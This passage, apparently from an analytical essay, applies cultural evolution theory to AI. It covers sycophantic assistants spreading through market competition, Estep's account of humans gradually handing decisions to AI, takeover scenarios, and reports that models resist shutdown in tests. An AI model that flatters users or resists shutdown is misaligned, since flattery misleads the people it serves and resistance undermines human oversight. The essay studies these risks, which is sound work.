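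A cultural variant also has to keep the people who adopt it. Ramsey and De Block (2015) argue in *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?* that cultural fitness should combine how readily people pick something up with how long they retain it. For example, two AI assistants might each be offered to a separate group of people. Every month, 30% of the people who don't use the flattering assistant take it up, and 20% of its users leave. The honest assistant attracts 15% of non-users a month and loses 5% of its users. After the first month, the flattering assistant has 30% of its group and the honest one has 15%. The honest one overtakes it in the eighth month, and in the long run they reach 75% and 60% respectively, so a researcher who measured only initial uptake would wrongly predict that the flattering assistant ends up with the larger share.

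Ramsey and De Block add that a fitness value holds only under the conditions in which it was measured. Male side-blotched lizards come in three colours, each with its own mating strategy. Orange males beat blue ones, blue beat yellow, and yellow beat orange, so no colour is the fittest overall. If AI assistants compete in the same way, a test between two of them may not predict what happens when a third enters the market.

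Counting copies is also a problem. Nichols and colleagues ask whether copying a song requires the same tune, the same key or the same words. If a company gives its new model the old one's friendly manner but different weights, it has copied the manner but not the model, so researchers need to decide which trait they are tracking before they count.

Fitness is hard to measure for these reasons, but it can still be used to make predictions. The simulated market run by Pilgrim and colleagues avoided circular reasoning because the experimenters set the payment rule before the competition began, so anyone could have predicted that agents using fewer tokens would spread. Nobody has yet published a comparable prediction for the real market. Until someone does, the framework remains open to Krasnow and Delton's criticism, cited by Nichols and colleagues, that cultural evolution research mostly redescribes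 group traits after the fact.

### Would ordinary social science do as well?

A claim can be testable and still add nothing new. In *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, the political scientist Samuel Bagg doubts that social scientists should work any differently even if every interesting social practice is an adaptation. Historians already knew, for example, that irrigation spread because it fed more people. And if we say that people copy prestigious people, we still need to find out why those people have prestige, which a sociologist would have asked anyway.

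*Culture does evolve* (2005) argues that the framework is more than a metaphor because heritable variation and competitive selection underlie both biology and culture. Bagg's criticism still applies, because a theory can be true without being very useful. In *Hanging on to the Edges*, Daniel Nettle observes that after about forty years of these ideas, calculations of cultural fitness have not become common in sociology and history journals.

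Bagg gives three reasons why Darwinian thinking helps biologists more than social scientists. So many pressures act on a human practice that it's hard to separate them. Researchers can't run the experiments that would settle the matter, such as assigning people a religion at random. And we know our own societies well enough to have thought of most of the explanations already.

The last two reasons are weaker for AI. Pilgrim and colleagues could change the payment rule in their market, run it again and look for traits that nobody had designed. AI systems therefore suit this approach better than most of human culture does. This advantage doesn't apply to studying how AI changes people, because researchers can't rerun a society.

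### Why would AI assistants become flatterers?

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. At least four accounts could explain why it might become common in a market for AI assistants, and they lead to different predictions.

| Account | Why assistants would flatter | What we should then see |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned optimisation | Training rewards answers that people rate highly, and people like agreement | Flattery appears during training, even at a company with no competitors |
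| Economics | Customers want a certain amount of flattery and companies supply it | Flattery settles at the level customers prefer |
| Game theory | A company that stayed honest would lose customers to one that didn't | Companies change together once a binding rule covers them all |
| Cultural evolution | Flattering assistants gain users and other developers copy them | Flattery spreads over several rounds, even if nobody knows why those assistants succeed |

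In a simple version of the game, two companies share 100 users equally if both are honest. If only one flatters its users, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both flatter, some users lose trust and leave, and each company keeps 45. Each company gets more users by flattering, whether or not the other does, yet both would prefer a rule against it. Companies that reason this way would switch to honesty as soon as an enforceable rule took effect, while companies that merely copy whoever is growing would switch only after seeing honest rivals do well.

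Existing studies support parts of several accounts. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) attributes sycophancy partly to training objectives that predispose models to affirm what users think. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who had used a sycophantic model rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The last two results bear on the two parts of cultural fitness, attracting users and keeping them, although saying they would return is weaker evidence than returning.

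*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found a limit to this demand. Its participants slightly preferred an ordinary chatbot to one that researchers had made more sycophantic. They also preferred newer models to older ones, but not because the newer ones flattered more. People may like flattery only in moderation. Economics would predict this result if companies have already found the level that customers want, but selection would also produce it if moderately flattering assistants gained the most users. The finding therefore counts only against the idea that competition must make assistants ever more sycophantic.

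To separate the accounts, researchers could first measure sycophancy at each stage of training. If it rises before any customer has used the model, competition between finished products can't be the direct cause. They could then use the full Price equation to separate selection from redesign. Suppose three assistants with equal numbers of users score 2, 4 and 6 out of 10 for flattery, an average of 4. A year later they have 20%, 30% and 50% of users, and each company has made its assistant one point more flattering. The average across users is now 5.6. Users moving between assistants account for 0.6 of the increase, and redesign for the other 1.0.

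The redesign could come from copying, planning or training. If developers changed their assistants only after a flattering rival had grown, that would suggest copying. If they changed them as soon as they learned of a rival's plans, game theory would explain it better. If assistants became more flattering whenever developers trained harder on user ratings, regardless of what rivals did, that would point to misaligned optimisation.

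The shape of the adoption curve would be much less informative. Nichols and colleagues report the philosopher Tim Lewens's objection to Henrich's argument from S-shaped curves. Henrich defines individual learning to include learning through interaction with one's social surroundings, so it overlaps with social learning, and either could produce an S-shaped curve.

Cultural evolution's most distinctive prediction is that selection can change traits nobody is trying to change. A theory that assumes competitors calculate their best strategy wouldn't predict the collapse of accuracy in the simulated market, because no agent there knew the payment rule. Economics might predict it, since Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that companies can look rational merely because the unlucky ones have gone bankrupt. In this case, cultural evolution is more a general version of Alchian's idea than a rival to economics.

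Deliberate design can also produce a well-adapted trait without any selection. *Cultural Selection*, a book on the philosophy of biology, argues that cultural selection isn't necessary to explain cultural adaptation and stresses the role of human agency. For example, an assistant may warn people about dangerous drug combinations because an engineer thought to add the warning. The assistant's popularity wouldn't show that competition produced the warning.

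### Handing over control without a struggle

Estep offers another explanation of how people could lose control, one that doesn't depend on natural selection or on an AI system that seeks power. Theorists such as Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom had argued that an AI system with almost any fixed goal would try to protect and improve itself and acquire resources, because doing so helps with most goals. Estep replies that today's language models have no fixed goal of their own and work on whatever their users ask for, which changes from one conversation to the next.

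But the companies that own the models already do these things for them by guarding the weights against theft, raising money for more computers and training more capable versions. As AI systems take over more of this work, people may hand them the decisions as well. Estep calls this "instrumental succession" and compares it to a car with two sets of controls, in which a self-driving system learns from a human driver until the driver's pedals no longer do anything.

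His main evidence is Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This shows how quickly people can hand over work, but writing code is different from deciding what to build, and Anthropic's engineers still direct and review what Claude writes. Better evidence would be a record of who decides how to spend money, which systems to shut down and what to train next.

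Estep warns against modelling AI on evolved organisms because AI systems don't inevitably die, compete for mates or have an inborn drive to reproduce. He sees some merit in Hendrycks's argument but thinks AI lacks or has little of several things that natural selection usually relies on, including truly new variation, large populations, reproduction and successive generations. He thinks models that resist shutdown in tests are probably imitating human writing. Boudry makes a similar argument about deception.

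Like Heylighen's point about self-preservation, this is a reason not to expect animal instincts in AI. It is a weaker objection to models of cultural evolution, which don't require mates or mortality. For example, a prompt can spread from company to company and disappear when nobody uses it. Estep himself relies on evolutionary comparisons, likening training on human text to the inheritance of acquired characteristics.

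Estep acknowledges that his account overlaps with those of Hendrycks and Kulveit, since competition gives companies a reason to delegate decisions to AI. The accounts differ on what would happen without competition. A company with no rivals would still want its AI systems to be secure and capable, and its managers might still find it convenient to let them make decisions. If delegation grew just as fast in monopolies as in competitive industries, Estep's account could explain that growth without selection.

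The difference matters for policy. Estep suggests that people might eventually help the major AI systems merge into one global system, which would end the competition that pushes them to acquire resources. He also suggests that humans merge with AI to protect themselves from extinction. Merging the AI systems would remove one cause of harmful selection, but it would leave no independent system to contain the merged one if something went wrong.

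### What spreads and what is worth keeping

Cultural evolution doesn't establish what we should protect. *A continuum of mindfulness* (2006), a commentary on work by Mesoudi and colleagues, warns against assuming that successful cultural traits improve genetic fitness, or even that people will consider them worth having. A model might predict that flattering assistants will win 60% of the market, but we would have to judge separately whether that would be bad.

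In the experiment with three assistants, people who chose the sycophantic one often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Someone who thinks a good life consists of getting what you want might approve of their choice, while someone who values honesty or independent judgement might not, even if the users were happy. More data on market share wouldn't settle this disagreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) helps by examining how people do on tasks as well as how much they like the assistant, but somebody still has to decide how much each should count.

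The framework's supporters can reply that it was never meant to supply values. Knowing what spreads is still useful to someone who already has values. Suppose one safety practice does 10 units of good a year and has an 80% chance of surviving each year, so it lasts five years on average and does 50 units of good in total. Another does only 3 units a year but has a 98% chance of surviving each year, so it lasts 50 years on average and does 150. If the second practice did 3 units of harm a year instead, lasting longer would make it much worse. A practice's fitness therefore affects how much total good or harm it does, but we need ethics to judge whether it is good or harmful.

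Writers who use the framework to recommend policies therefore bring in values from outside it. Wilson wants leaders to select for the welfare of the whole system, and Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies to decide how much each kind of human influence matters. These may be good choices, but evolution doesn't justify them. Hanson's use of "adaptive" as a standard for culture is harder to defend, because the word can make a lasting culture sound like a good one.

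### Where the framework applies

Boudry and Friederich place evolving populations along several dimensions, and the framework's usefulness is also a matter of degree. It depends on how many variants compete, how often people copy them, and whether researchers can tell in advance what makes a variant succeed.

| How well it applies | Conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Many variants, recognisable inheritance, repeated rounds of copying, and a measure of fitness that doesn't depend on the outcome | Prompts in a simulated market, and possibly AI practices that spread among thousands of hospitals |
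| Partly | Few competitors, people who plan ahead, or ideas that people rebuild instead of copying | Safety policies at the leading AI companies, and beliefs that people get from chatbots |
| Not at all | A single unit with no competitors, a one-off event, or a question about what is good | A singleton after a sudden takeover, the survival of humanity as a whole, and the choice of which values to keep |

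The same company can belong in different rows depending on the question. Six leading developers are too few for strong statistical claims about which company's culture will win. But each may compare thousands of prompts or versions of a model and keep those with the best scores. Selection could therefore explain well what a company's assistant is like, even if its chief executive's decisions explain why the company exists, whom it sells to and when it stops.
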